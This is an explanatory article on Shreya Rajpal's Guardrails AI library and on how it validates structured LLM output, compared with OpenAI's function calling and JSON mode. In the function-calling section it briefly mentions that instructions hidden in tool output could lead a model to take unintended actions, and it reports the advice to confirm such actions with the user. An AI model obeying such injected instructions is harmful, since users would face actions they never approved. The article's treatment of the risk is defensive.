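# Shreya Rajpal on validating structured LLM output and on providers' JSON and function-calling modes

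## Why software needs predictable model output, and how Rajpal came to the problem

Shreya Rajpal is a machine-learning engineer who created Guardrails AI, an open-source Python library, in early 2023. The library works between a program and a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. It tests the model's output against rules the developer has written and can send back answers that fail for correction. Rajpal argued that developers would still need such a layer outside the model, however good the models became. OpenAI and other companies that sell access to models have since built part of the same assurance into their own services, so her 2023 argument can now be compared with what happened.

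### What a program needs from a model

An LLM produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one, which is called sampling. Ordinary sampling doesn't exclude any token. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of a curly brace, which a model can produce even where it would make the surrounding data invalid.

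A person reading the answer can skip over a stray brace. A program usually can't. While building Guardrails, Rajpal liked to test it on her own Chase credit card agreement, as she explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Keeping the AI Revolution on the Rails*. She wanted a model to pull out the key terms as JSON, a text format in which programs exchange data. A simplified result, with invented figures, might look like this:

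```json
{"fee_name": "Late payment", "fee_usd": 40, "interest_rate": 21.5}
```

Each field has a name and a value, so a program that receives this line can look up `interest_rate` and use the number in a calculation. The model might instead write a sentence stating that the rate is 21.5 percent, put the number under `apr`, or return the words "about 21.5". A person would learn much the same thing from any of these, but the program wouldn't find a number under `interest_rate`. It would either stop with an error or pass something wrong to the next step.

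Developers therefore write down what they expect in a schema, a formal description of the fields, types and allowed values that an output must have. A type is the kind of value a field may hold, such as a number, text or a list. The schema for the card agreement would require all three fields, with text in the first and numbers in the other two. Output in a fixed, machine-readable form like this is called structured output.

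A schema specifies only the form of the output. The line above would still be valid JSON with the right fields and types if the agreement set the rate at 24 percent. Structural checks test for valid JSON, required fields, types and allowed values, while semantic checks test whether the content is right, for instance whether the source document supports it. Rajpal wanted both kinds from the start. For the card agreement she wanted, among other things, an interest rate that was a number within a sensible range and a description that related to the item it described.

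The need for predictable output is general, because most conventional software cannot process prose. *A Layered Architecture for Developing and Enhancing Capabilities in Large Language Model-based Software Systems* (2024) concludes from this that a model must return something the next component can parse, meaning split into its parts by rule. By 2026 software researchers were treating unstructured output as a recognised fault. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) catalogued nine poor coding practices in programs that use LLMs. They list 62 sources for one of these, "No Structured Output", more than for any other. Most of the sources are documentation, blogs and code repositories, so the count measures how often practitioners raise the problem and is little evidence of how often programs break. The researchers also found at least one of the nine practices in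 73.5 percent of 692 open-source projects, but that figure does not show how common "No Structured Output" is by itself.

Developers have several ways to get structure:

- They can ask for it in the prompt, the written instructions that go to the model with each request, and rely on the model to comply.
- With function calling, the subject of OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), the developer supplies a schema for each available function, and the model returns a function's name and its arguments as JSON.
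- JSON mode is a provider setting for getting valid JSON back, whatever fields the JSON happens to contain.
- Constrained decoding blocks, at each sampling step, every token that would break a given grammar or schema.
- Checking afterwards leaves the sampling alone and tests the finished text with separate code, which can then reject the text, repair it or request another attempt.

Guardrails is mainly a tool for checking afterwards, though it also writes the request for a particular format into the prompt.

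### From self-driving cars to Guardrails

Rajpal had worked in AI since 2014, well before most of the developers she would later address. She studied at IIT Delhi and then earned a master's degree at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. According to The Org's *Shreya Rajpal*, she joined the self-driving startup Drive.ai in July 2018 and stayed for about a year. She worked on perception, which turns sensor readings into an account of what surrounds the car. According to QCon SF's *Shreya Rajpal*, she developed computer vision models for it. She then spent two years at Apple, first in its Special Projects Group, where she reported to Ian Goodfellow, who invented an influential early method for generating images.

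In August 2021, Rajpal became a founding engineer at Predibase, a machine learning infrastructure company, where she led the infrastructure work. In her AI Engineer Summit talk, *Trust, but Verify*, Rajpal (2023) recalled how frustrating she had found training models, which meant gathering a costly dataset, trying many settings, and then getting the result into service. The startup she had joined aimed to make this easier.

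Guardrails grew out of Rajpal's own projects. In late 2022, like many other engineers, she was building small applications on top of LLMs, including the then-popular kind that lets a user chat with a private collection of documents. They worked well much of the time, but when they didn't do what she wanted, she had few ways to make them. AI Engineer's *Shreya Rajpal* dates the library's introduction to March 2023, the month she left Predibase, according to The Org. By mid-May, when she appeared on Latent Space's *Guaranteed quality and structure in LLM outputs*, she was working on it full-time.

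### Her diagnosis

Rajpal starts explaining the problem by noting that the developer did not train the model. In earlier machine learning, a team whose model failed on some kind of input could collect more examples of that input and retrain the model. A developer who rents a model through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another, can only change the prompt. Developers add more instructions, then capital letters, then exclamation marks, and Rajpal told The Cognitive Revolution that this seemed "woefully inadequate".

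This was close to the truth in early 2023. But she still called English the only available tool at the summit in October, four months after OpenAI began letting developers send a schema with the prompt. She also overstated how little control developers had over version updates. She said users of commercial models typically have none, and that she had seen prompts stop working after a silent change. Silent changes did happen, but OpenAI already let developers pin a dated version of a model, and in July 2023 it promised to keep the March version of GPT-4 available until at least June 2024. Developers could therefore keep using the same version for a little over a year, though not indefinitely. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues list failure to pin a version as a poor practice.

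Rajpal next considered who receives the output. GitHub Copilot, which she named as her favourite AI tool, suggests code while a programmer types. She pointed out that when Copilot is wrong, the programmer ignores the suggestion and moves on. A ChatGPT user can similarly explain the mistake and ask again. In both cases a person checks the output, mostly without thinking about it, and that check is lost when no person is involved.

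She was most interested in uses of the second kind, where the model is a component of a larger program. One of her examples was an automated receptionist for a small business, which has to find out who is free, book the appointment and avoid asking callers for private information. Another was AutoPR, a tool a contributor built with Guardrails. It reads a description of a software problem and drafts a change to the code, so the files it names have to exist and the edits have to fit them. A little invention that would be harmless in a writing assistant makes the code change impossible to apply.

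At the summit Rajpal contrasted this with how a database behaves. A database queried for how much a customer spent last month returns the answer that matches its stored records every time. Engineers can build one system on top of another because each layer can rely on the one below. An LLM may give different answers when asked the same question several times, and when one model call depends on the output of an earlier one, the errors compound. If each of ten steps succeeds 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, and no step can recover from an earlier failure, the whole chain succeeds about 82 percent of the time.

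As evidence that model output varies, Rajpal described an experiment in which her team used LLMs to grade outputs. They ran it five times with identical settings and the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, set to zero. The benchmark figures still differed between runs. She didn't say by how much, so it's unclear whether the variation would have mattered to an application.

Rajpal called non-determinism the root cause of unreliable AI products, but this confuses variation with error. A model could give the same wrong answer every time, or vary its wording between runs while still getting every field right, which would not harm the program using its output. The program suffers because nothing guarantees that the model will follow its instructions on a given request. Rajpal made this point too, and it is the stronger argument because it would hold even if the model were perfectly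 repeatable. Her commercial evidence in the same talk is weaker. She showed charts from the investment firm Sequoia in which AI-first companies kept a smaller share of their users after a month than other software companies did, and she attributed the difference to unreliability. Users also stop using products whose only appeal is novelty, and the charts can't distinguish between these explanations.

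### The comparison with self-driving cars

Rajpal had already met a version of this problem in self-driving cars. In the cars she described, a perception model trained on data passed its output to a decision system that relied more on rules. The model was powerful but sometimes misjudged a scene, and the decision system had to act on its output. Engineers therefore had to make the boundary between the two robust, so that perception errors did not lead to bad decisions. She told Latent Space that Drive.ai had no fully end-to-end system, in which deep learning would handle all of the driving. It used smaller learned components, with some kind of guarantee where they connected to the rest of the system, followed by more predictable components.

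In an LLM application, the LLM takes the place of perception, and the program that consumes its JSON takes the place of the rule-based decision system. A validator sits between them. It is code or a model that tests one requirement on the output and reports pass or fail. Rajpal thought the checks belonged there because training could never cover all the rare, odd things users would do.

In some respects a car is the easier case. A company that trains its own perception model can fix a recurring fault in the model itself, as well as catching it in the model's output. Rajpal said LLM developers could not make that kind of fix. A car also has more than one kind of sensor, while a paragraph of LLM output comes with no second signal to check it against. Rajpal recalled that at Drive.ai cameras and lidar (laser ranging) together gave a better picture than lidar alone, and she saw such a second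 signal as a way to verify the first.

For some tasks, the developer can supply something to check the output against. A database query can run against a test copy of the database, and software can compare a summary, sentence by sentence, with the document it summarises. Other tasks offer nothing to compare with. Rajpal thought a requirement that a text be funny, for example, was "next to impossible to validate". The value of a boundary check therefore depends on whether something outside the model can show that the output is wrong. Structure is easy to check because the output can be compared with the schema.

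### The record and her stake in it

Most of Rajpal's recorded arguments about structured output date from 2023. The two longest sources, the Latent Space and Cognitive Revolution interviews, come from that spring, apparently within a few weeks of each other, since she had released checks for summaries on the morning of one and the week before the other. Both took place before OpenAI announced function calling on 13 June. The summit talk came after that announcement and makes the same case in a more polished form.

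Her later appearances move away from this subject. TWIML AI's *Ensuring LLM Safety for Production Applications with Shreya Rajpal* (2023) is mainly about hallucination, meaning fluent but unsupported statements, and how to evaluate models. On ODSC's AiX Podcast, in *Mitigating AI Risk in Practice with Guardrails AI with Shreya Rajpal* (2025), she discusses failures such as the Air Canada chatbot that misinformed customers. Neural Compass' *How Do We Put Guardrails on AI?* (2025) covers testing by simulation. Her company, Guardrails AI, published its most direct comparison of function calling, JSON mode and prompting in *JSON mode all I want is structured data*, which a colleague wrote. It is good evidence of what the company told developers but only indirect evidence of what Rajpal thought.

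She also had a commercial interest in the answer, as chief executive of the company built around the library. The company raised $7.5 million in 2024, according to GeekWire's *Guardrails AI, a startup co-founded by Seattle tech vet Diego Oppenheimer*. Lowenstein Sandler's *Lowenstein Represents Zetta Venture Partners in Seed Funding Round in Guardrails AI* lists her former manager Goodfellow among the individual investors, along with Logan Kilpatrick, one of the three people who signed OpenAI's function-calling announcement. Harvey, which makes AI agents for legal work, has since bought the company (Harvey, 2026).

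Rajpal's commercial stake does not make her diagnosis wrong. She ran into the problem as a developer before she had a company to promote, and she told Latent Space that she was "biased" towards combining LLMs with rules because she had designed Guardrails that way. Her stake matters more for the claim that the checks should come from outside the model provider. In the same interview, she said that structure and types were the most popular use of the library, and providers were best placed to take over that work because they control the sampling.

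## The 2023 design: specify, check and ask again

Guardrails had no access to a model's sampling, so in 2023 it worked only before and after the model call. Developers wrapped the call in a "guard", which returned checked data instead of raw text. The guard accepted any function that took a string and returned one, so developers could use it with models from any provider.

### Writing the specification

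Developers wrote their requirements in RAIL, short for Reliable AI Markup Language. It is a dialect of XML, a format that organises a document with nested, named tags. A simplified specification for Rajpal's credit card agreement, with invented limits, might look like this:

```xml
<rail version="0.1">
  <output>
    <string name="fee_name" description="Name of the fee"
            format="two-words" on-fail-two-words="fix" />
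    <float name="fee_usd" description="Fee in US dollars" />
    <float name="interest_rate" description="Purchase rate in percent"
           format="valid-range: 0 36" on-fail-valid-range="reask" />
  </output>
  <prompt>
    Extract the terms described below from this agreement.
    {document}
    {output_schema}
  </prompt>
</rail>
```

Each tag inside `output` gives the type of a field, and `float` means a number that may have decimals. The `format` attribute lists the value's requirements, and the `on-fail` attribute sets what the library does when the value fails to meet one. Here a fee name must be two words long and the interest rate must be between 0 and 36.

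Rajpal told Latent Space that "why XML?" was the question she heard most. She had started with Python classes but found them too wordy for someone who only wanted to list the fields of an answer. She also tried TypeScript, a programming language with declared data types, but had to pack everything she wanted to tell the model about a field into the field's name. In XML, each field could have a description, requirements and failure handling, all kept separate from any fields nested inside it. She took the idea for the failure handling from web pages, where a developer can set what happens when a button is clicked. She also wanted non-programmers to be able to read a specification, and she tried RAIL out on friends who weren't engineers.

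Most of these reasons concern the people writing the specification. The only one about the model is that a description attached to a field works as a small prompt and improves the answer. Other schema formats can carry descriptions too, and Rajpal didn't treat XML as essential. Some developers hated it, and by May 2023 she had a version in ordinary code under way. Guardrails later accepted schemas written as classes in Pydantic, a Python library, but at first it still converted them to XML for the prompt. *Validating Outputs*, a tutorial that the model provider Cohere wrote with the Guardrails AI team, shows an example of this conversion.

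### From specification to prompt

The first version of the library then compiled the specification into a prompt by copying in the XML, putting a sentence before it to explain that it described the information to extract, and adding an instruction to "ONLY return a valid JSON object". Guardrails AI called this step a "passthrough operation" in its early 2023 introduction to the project. The copied XML included the failure policies, which were of no use to the model and which later versions removed from the prompt. Rajpal had complained that developers were reduced to writing prompts in capital letters. Her library's prompt also used capitals, but Guardrails also checked whether the model had complied.

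Rajpal cared about compilation because it made Guardrails, rather than the user, responsible for repairing the prompt when a model update broke it. She told The Cognitive Revolution that the specification was the contract between the user and Guardrails. Guardrails then had to find the wording that suited each model. GPT-3.5, for example, tended to surround its JSON with pleasantries. A contributor experimented with the instructions until users mostly got the JSON alone, and Rajpal said the same specification then worked for both GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

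In practice, developers had to add a separate block of instructions to a RAIL file before using it with a chat model, although they could leave the description of the output unchanged, according to Guardrails AI's *Using Guardrails with Chat Models*. They also got better prompts only when they upgraded the library. The checks were the more dependable part of the contract, because a rule that a rate must lie between 0 and 36 gives the same result whichever model produced the number.

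### One failed field

Suppose the model reads the agreement and drops a decimal point:

```json
{"fee_name": "Late payment", "fee_usd": 40, "interest_rate": 215}
```

The library now runs its validators field by field, one for each requirement in the specification, and any check that fails returns an error message. All three values have the right type, and "Late payment" has two words. The interest rate is out of range, and the developer has set its failure policy to re-ask, so the library replaces the number with a record of what went wrong:

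```json
{"interest_rate": {
  "incorrect_value": 215,
  "error_messages": ["Value 215 is greater than 36."]
}}
```

It sends this record to the model with the schema and a request for a correction. If the model answers 21.5, the library merges that into the earlier answer, keeps the two fields that had already passed, and validates again:

```json
{"fee_name": "Late payment", "fee_usd": 40, "interest_rate": 21.5}
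```

When several fields fail, the library combines the failures into a single re-ask, which Rajpal chose to limit delay. In *Accurate AI Information Retrieval with Guardrails*, Mohiuddin (2024) tested the real agreement with GPT-4 Turbo, which returned a three-word fee name on the first call and an acceptable one on the second.

Rajpal said that the library asks again only about the parts that are wrong, but in the re-ask printed in full in Cohere's tutorial, it sent back the entire JSON answer with the bad value marked. The task was to extract data from a doctor's note about a rash on a patient's "face & hair", and the schema allowed four values for the affected area: head, face, neck or chest. The model first answered "Face & Head", which wasn't on the list. After the re-ask it answered "Face", and the output passed validation.

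The corrected answer is arguably worse than the original, since the note mentions hair and the final record doesn't. The re-ask prompt contained the faulty answer, the error message and the schema but not the doctor's note, so the model could only adjust its earlier answer. In the credit card example, a model without the agreement would have to guess where the decimal point belonged in 215, and both 2.15 and 21.5 would pass the range check. In a chatbot example at the AI Engineer Summit, Rajpal described a re-ask that did include the source text, which makes the prompt longer but lets the model look the answer up again.

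### Choosing what happens after a failure

Re-asking was one of several failure policies. Guardrails AI's *Use Guardrails via RAIL* lists seven, shown here as they would apply to a fee that the model has named "Foreign transaction fee" when the limit is two words:

| Policy | What the library does | What the program receives |
|---|---|---|
| `reask` | Sends the error to the model and requests a correction | A new name, if the model supplies a valid one |
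| `fix` | Keeps the first two words | "Foreign transaction" |
| `filter` | Removes the failed field | The other fields, without a fee name |
| `refrain` | Withholds the whole output | Nothing |
| `exception` | Raises an error | An error that the program must handle |
| `noop` | Logs the failure and does nothing else | "Foreign transaction fee" |
| `fix_reask` | Applies the fix, checks again, and re-asks if that fails | "Foreign transaction" |

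Rajpal wouldn't name a best policy, because she couldn't know how much error a given application could tolerate. She thought re-asking was most effective where a failed output was useless, and that filtering suited summaries with a few poor sentences. The default policy, `noop`, only logged the failure and still passed the answer to the program. This was much weaker than the rule she gave at the summit, that a program should use an output only if every check passes.

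She preferred to fix small errors in ordinary code when the remedy was obvious. Her example was a database query with a slightly wrong table name. The library could send the query back to the model, but substituting the closest match among the existing tables is faster and avoids another model call. This works well if the query uses `employee` and the only similar table is `employees`. It is riskier if the model has written `orders_202` and the database has both `orders_2022` and `orders_2023`. The two-word fix has a similar weakness, since it would turn "Over the limit" into "Over the", which passes the check but is meaningless.

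Guardrails AI has since become more cautious about automatic correction. Its *Error and Remediation* recommends re-asks and fixes for simple uses, and raising exceptions for more complex ones so that the developer's code can choose a response based on which check failed. In Guardrails, neither re-asking nor fixing works with streaming, where the user sees the text as the model produces it.

### What re-asking costs

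Every re-ask is another model call. As a hypothetical example, suppose 80 percent of answers pass on the first attempt and one re-ask repairs half of those that fail. Out of 100 requests, 80 pass immediately and 20 go back to the model, which corrects 10. The result is 90 passes from 120 calls, an average of 1.2 calls per request.

In general, if a share *p* passes at first and a re-ask repairs a share *r* of the failures, the final pass rate is *p* + (1 − *p*)*r* and the average number of calls is 1 + (1 − *p*). In the example, the last 10 passes took 20 extra calls, or two each. If a second re-ask also repaired half of the remaining failures, 95 percent would pass at an average of 1.3 calls. It would probably repair fewer, since answers that still fail after one correction are likely to be the hard ones.

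The delay is uneven around this average, since most users in the example wait for one call and a fifth wait for two. Rajpal had worried about delay when she designed the library, but she found that people building anything other than chatbots were surprisingly willing to wait for a correct answer. She also noticed that a structured specification sometimes took fewer tokens than the same requirements in English, which would offset part of the cost. She gave no figures for this saving or for how often re-asking succeeded. At the summit she said that running generated queries in a test database and re-asking after errors had "substantially improved" their correctness, but she did not say how correct they were before or after. Her account therefore lacks a value for *r*, on which the case for re-asking largely depends.

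### What the validators could test

The simplest validators test a value against a fixed rule, such as a type, a range or a list of allowed values. The rule can be wrong. Cohere's schema, for instance, limits a patient's age to between 0 and 100, so it would reject a correct record for someone aged 101. The developer can also believe a check is running when it isn't, because by default Guardrails put requirements it didn't support in the prompt but never tested them. This happened to some requirements in the company's own credit card example.

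That example also shows how much a type check can miss. In the output that Guardrails AI printed, the foreign transaction fee is 3.0 and the late payment fee is 40.0. The agreement sets the first at 3 percent and the second at up to 40 dollars. The schema let one field hold either kind of amount, so both numbers passed, and a program reading them couldn't tell dollars from percentages. A range check can miss errors too. The agreement charges 19.49 percent on purchases and 29.49 percent on cash advances, and if a model confused the two, its output would still pass any sensible range check.

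Rajpal was more excited by checks that ran the output. She described one to Latent Space for text-to-SQL, in which a model translates a user's English question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. When the application started, the check set up a sandbox, a test database isolated from the real one. It ran each generated query there and sent any error message back to the model for correction. Developers could add validators to block private tables or columns, or commands that delete or change data.

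Those blocks matter because the developer determines how isolated the check is. According to Guardrails AI's *Valid SQL* (2024), the validator builds a local test database if the developer supplies a schema. If the developer supplies a connection to an existing database, it runs the query there. If the developer supplies neither, it checks only the syntax.

A query passes if it runs without an error, which doesn't mean that it answers the question. In Guardrails AI's *Natural Language to Bug Free SQL*, the request is for the name of the employee with the highest salary, and the model correctly returns:

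```sql
SELECT name FROM employees ORDER BY salary DESC LIMIT 1;
```

`DESC` sorts the salaries from highest to lowest. Without it, the query would still run without an error but would return the lowest-paid employee. Researchers were still working on this kind of failure when Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, tested ways to make a system abstain and warn the user instead of failing silently.

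For summaries, Rajpal's validator scored each sentence on its similarity to passages in the source document, and the library could remove any sentence that scored below a threshold set by the developer. Another check compared the summary's sentences with one another to catch repetition. But similarity is a rough test of truth. "The card has an annual fee" and "the card has no annual fee" are about the same thing and share nearly all their words, so the wrong one may well score highly. By October Rajpal had supplemented similarity with classifiers trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, which are better at catching contradictions.

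A developer could also make a second model call to ask whether the output met the requirement. Rajpal used this sparingly. She compared using a model call for a narrow question, such as whether a reply was abusive, to using "a jackhammer to crack open a walnut", and preferred a small classifier.

### When the checker is also a model

Rajpal had presented Guardrails as a way to put something predictable around an unpredictable model, as engineers had done in self-driving cars, but some of her validators were models too. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed her for The Cognitive Revolution, saw this as a difficulty. He called the result "layered non-determinism" because another model might reduce the errors but would add randomness of its own.

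Rajpal agreed that asking GPT-4 to judge an answer was "not deterministic at all", though she still counted it as an extra layer of security. Rules written in code are fully predictable. She placed small models that developers train on their own data between these two. Developers can get repeatable results from such models by fixing the random seed, the starting number from which software generates its random choices. She had used "deterministic" to mean a combination of all these methods.

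Her reply addresses randomness better than error. With a fixed seed, a classifier gives the same verdict on the same text every time, but that verdict may be wrong. An inconsistent judge can still be useful if it catches enough mistakes. If 10 answers in 100 were wrong and a judge caught 8 of them, only 2 would get through, even if another run caught a different 8. The judge would have to catch mistakes that the first model missed, which is less likely when the same model does both jobs. Rajpal's preference for varied validators helps here, since a rule, a small classifier and a large model are unlikely to miss all the same mistakes. Her experiment with LLM graders, whose scores changed between identical runs, supports Labenz's position.

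Rajpal had no validator for qualities such as humour and wit. For marketing copy, she suggested to Latent Space splitting the text into parts, such as a title, a short description and a longer account of the product, and testing each for things like length, readability and required points. A dull advertisement could pass all of those tests, so someone would still have to read it. Rajpal also wanted a person to confirm the output when a mistake would have serious consequences, even if the software had scored it.

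## What Rajpal expected providers to solve, and the arrival of function calling and JSON mode

About four weeks before OpenAI announced function calling, a Latent Space host asked Rajpal which weaknesses of LLMs she was betting would last and which she expected to disappear. The host said many people assumed that anything that didn't work now would work in a year. GPT-4 was about to accept prompts of 32,000 tokens, which might threaten some of what Guardrails did.

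Rajpal expected that within a year models would take longer prompts, respond faster and use less memory, which would make them cheaper to run. She also assumed that providers would add some guardrails of their own. The web addresses in OpenAI's output now tended to be valid, which she took as a sign that providers had started doing so.

She then named four problems that larger models and more data would not solve. The same input could still give different outputs. Providers would keep changing models that developers were already using. Users would always enter inputs that no test or training set had covered. Different applications would need different rules.

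OpenAI soon delivered the improvements Rajpal had predicted. In June it released a version of GPT-3.5 that accepted prompts four times as long, and cut the standard version's input price by a quarter. In November it introduced GPT-4 Turbo, which accepted prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, or more than 300 pages, at a third of GPT-4's price for input and half its price for output. These were fairly safe predictions for Rajpal, who had worked on making models efficient and whose husband's research group at Stanford was studying designs that allowed longer prompts.

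### The four problems she expected to last

Rajpal was too pessimistic about reproducibility. She told Latent Space that setting the temperature to zero is not the same as fixing the random seed, and that the coming improvements would not solve the problem. Within six months OpenAI gave developers a `seed` setting, which made a model return consistent answers "most of the time". That helps a developer rerun a failed request to find out what went wrong, but a program still couldn't depend on getting the same answer each time.

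Rajpal's complaint about model updates was fair for developers who used a general name such as `gpt-4`, because OpenAI automatically moved those names to new versions and admitted that a new version might do worse on some tasks. But OpenAI described the June 2023 upgrade as the first for the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models it had announced in March. The broken prompt Rajpal had described a month earlier therefore probably involved an older model or an unannounced change.

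The argument from rare inputs is stronger for content than for form, because a schema stays the same however unusual the input is. `interest_rate` must be a number even in an agreement unlike any the model has seen. Rajpal could therefore write a dependable check for this rule, but a provider could also enforce it without anticipating the inputs.

Her fourth and strongest reason was that no single rule would suit every product. Rajpal had met someone building a product for content creators who found commercial models too cleaned-up to sound authentic, though most people would agree that a chatbot shouldn't swear. Rajpal (2024) says in *Building the Next Generation of Reliable AI* that by the following February she had spoken with more than ten organisations that specifically wanted models able to produce profanity. She also gave the example of financial advice, which is a helpful feature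 in a small company's savings app but a regulatory risk for a bank.

Rajpal told The Cognitive Revolution that it would be hard to leave correctness entirely to a model or its provider, because correctness means different things to different people. But she speculated that developers might eventually send a configuration with every request, describing the output they wanted and how to check it. She stressed that this was hypothetical. The interview came out on 23 May, according to Metacast's *Keeping the AI Revolution on the Rails with Shreya Rajpal* (2023). Three weeks later, OpenAI launched a feature that let developers send a description of the output's form.

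Rajpal hadn't put structured output on either of her lists, although it was the most popular use of her library, Guardrails. She had recommended Guardrails even to developers who wanted only structured output, because it spared them from writing and adjusting prompts. Her four reasons applied least to this use, since a developer who needs unusual fields or types can write them into a schema and send it to the provider.

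### Function calling

OpenAI introduced function calling on 13 June 2023 for new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One of its examples was a user asking about the weather in Boston, which a model can't know without looking it up. The exchange has four steps:

1. The developer's program sends the question together with a description of each available function. The description includes a JSON Schema, a standard way to write down fields and types. Here it asks for a `location`, as text, and a `unit`, either Celsius or Fahrenheit.
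2. The model either replies in ordinary text or returns the name of a function and its arguments, such as `{"location": "Boston", "unit": "fahrenheit"}`.
3. The program reads the arguments and runs the function. The model runs nothing itself.
4. The program sends the result back to the model, which uses it to answer the user.

Willison (2023), a software developer who blogs about LLMs, described this loop on launch day. The next day, Willison pointed to a use that needs only the first two steps. The programmer Kyle McDonald had written a function schema for the facts he wanted from Los Angeles police news articles. The model returned those facts as arguments, and McDonald's code never called a function with them. OpenAI had also suggested using function calling to extract data, with an example that collects names, birthdays and locations from a Wikipedia article.

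For Rajpal's credit card agreement, the developer might send this:

```json
{
  "name": "record_terms",
  "description": "Record the terms of a credit card agreement",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "fee_name": {"type": "string", "description": "Name of the fee"},
      "fee_usd": {"type": "number", "description": "Fee in US dollars"},
      "interest_rate": {"type": "number",
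                        "description": "Purchase rate in percent"}
    },
    "required": ["fee_name", "fee_usd", "interest_rate"]
  }
}
```

The developer can also ask the model to call this function, which makes a reply in prose less likely. The schema includes much of what Rajpal had put into RAIL, such as a description for each field. It cannot include a failure policy, because function calling did nothing after the model answered.

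OpenAI got this behaviour by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on chosen examples. The new versions learned to recognise when a request called for a function and to return JSON that fitted its schema. This made the right format more likely but didn't change how sampling worked, so the model could still omit a required field, invent one or return broken JSON. OpenAI promised only that developers would get structured data "more reliably". The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Structured Outputs and announces DevDay events* reports that OpenAI later measured the June version of GPT-4 at under 40 percent compliance on complex schemas, though simple schemas like the one above are easier to follow.

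Even if the output fit the schema perfectly, its values would be unchecked, so a mix-up between the purchase and cash-advance rates would still get through. OpenAI also warned that text returned by an outside tool could contain instructions that led the model to take unintended actions. It advised developers to add a check outside the model by asking the user to confirm actions with real consequences, such as sending an email or buying something, before the program took them.

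### JSON mode

JSON mode followed on 6 November 2023, for developers who wanted JSON without describing a function. They turned it on by setting `response_format` to `{"type": "json_object"}`. The next day, Mazur (2023) quoted OpenAI's documentation in *Experimenting with GPT-4 Turbo’s JSON mode*. According to the documentation, models told to return JSON would occasionally produce output that a program couldn't parse, but with JSON mode on, a model could "only generate strings that parse into valid JSON".

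This was a firmer promise than function calling had offered, but it covered less. The following output would satisfy it:

```json
{"apr": "about 21.5"}
```

The JSON is valid, but a program looking for a number under `interest_rate` would still fail. An empty pair of braces would also be valid. OpenAI acknowledged the gap at its 2024 developer conference, where Willison recorded it as saying that function calling had "helped a bit" and that JSON mode could still produce invented parameters and wrong types.

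| | Valid JSON | Required fields and types | Correct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling, June 2023 | More likely | More likely | Unchecked |
| JSON mode, November 2023 | Promised | Left to the prompt | Unchecked |
| Guardrails | Checked afterwards | Checked afterwards | Checked where a suitable validator exists |

The models were also getting better at following a format. OpenAI reported that its new GPT-3.5 Turbo did 38 percent better in internal tests on tasks such as producing JSON, XML and YAML, another text format for data. OpenAI didn't give the starting score, so the number of remaining failures is unknown. Such gains reduced the number of answers that Guardrails had to send back.

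### How Guardrails changed

On 7 September 2023, between the two launches, Guardrails AI (2023) released version 0.2.0, which let developers specify an output in Pydantic instead of RAIL. In the company's example, a `Movie` class contains a `Director` class, which requires a two-word name and a whole number for the year of birth. The line `Guard.from_pydantic(Movie)` turns the `Movie` class into a guard.

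Pydantic suited function calling because it can export a class as a JSON Schema. A developer could write one class, send its schema to the provider and use the same class to check the response. But this fit doesn't show that function calling prompted the change. Rajpal was already working on a version in ordinary code in May, and the release announcement explains Pydantic support as a way to embed Guardrails directly in an application, without mentioning function calling.

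Guardrails AI built an integration with OpenAI's functions. In an undated tutorial, the company defines a schema for a director with a name and a list of films, each with a rank, a title and some details. The prompt is just "Generate data about a movie director", and it doesn't include the schema or ask for JSON. The provider receives the schema separately, and Guardrails validates the result.

The tutorial is poor evidence that the validation worked. The returned data at the top fits the declared class, but the "Validated Output" in the log further down doesn't. It puts everything inside an extra `director` field, includes awards and a nationality that aren't in the class, and leaves out the films' ranks and details. Most likely, someone changed the class and left an old log in place.

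By early 2025, Guardrails AI had stated the arrangement as a general rule on the project's main GitHub page, *guardrails-ai/guardrails*. If a model supports function calling, the library uses it to generate structured data. For other models, it adds the schema to the prompt, as it had done from the beginning. For models that support it, function calling thus replaced the part of the 2023 design that turned a specification into a prompt, while the library kept its checks.

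Keeping both routes made sense for a library that had to work with any model. Rajpal had told The Cognitive Revolution that she expected a wide range of providers at different prices and speeds, and expected them to have a strong incentive to match the OpenAI features developers had built around. Until they did, someone using a cheaper or open model needed the old method.

Guardrails AI 0.3.0 came out on 20 December, six weeks after JSON mode. In *Announcing Guardrails AI 0.3.0*, Rajpal (2023) introduced support for models from Anthropic and Hugging Face, checks on the user's input, and streaming. For streamed JSON, the library collected pieces of output until they formed a usable fragment, then tested that fragment against the matching part of the schema. Her example used `text-davinci-003`, an older OpenAI model without function calling.

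The three new validators in that release all checked content, looking for toxic language, mentions of competitors, and answers that strayed from a permitted topic. The topic check used a small classifier first, then used GPT-3.5 if the classifier's confidence was low. In the company's experiments, adding GPT-3.5 raised accuracy by 15 percent but more than doubled the delay in the worst case. All three checks would still have been needed even if a provider enforced the format of an answer.

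### The case against relying on prompts and training

At the AI Engineer Summit in October 2023, Rajpal addressed a question she said people often asked: why add a validation layer instead of writing a better prompt or using a better fine-tuned model?

She replied that prompts offered no guarantee, because nothing forces a model to follow them. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, offered no guarantee either, because the model may ignore the right facts even when retrieval supplies them. In her later talk, she called this technique "prompting on steroids".

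She supported this with her team's grading experiment, in which scores differed across five identical runs. She didn't say how large the differences were, which model and benchmark the team used, or whether they had pinned a model version. Varying scores make it hard to choose between two prompts that score almost the same, but they don't show that a model disobeyed an instruction. Her claim doesn't really need the experiment, though, because ordinary sampling can always produce a token that the prompt forbids.

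Rajpal objected to training mostly because of its cost. By February 2024 she rated fine-tuning's effectiveness as "fantastic" but marked it down on cost, control and ease of use. She acknowledged that an off-the-shelf model with the right fine-tuning would be "great". OpenAI had supplied roughly that for structured output in June 2023. It had paid for the training once, and any developer could use the result. The cost argument still applied to requirements specific to one organisation, such as a bank's list of subjects its chatbot must avoid.

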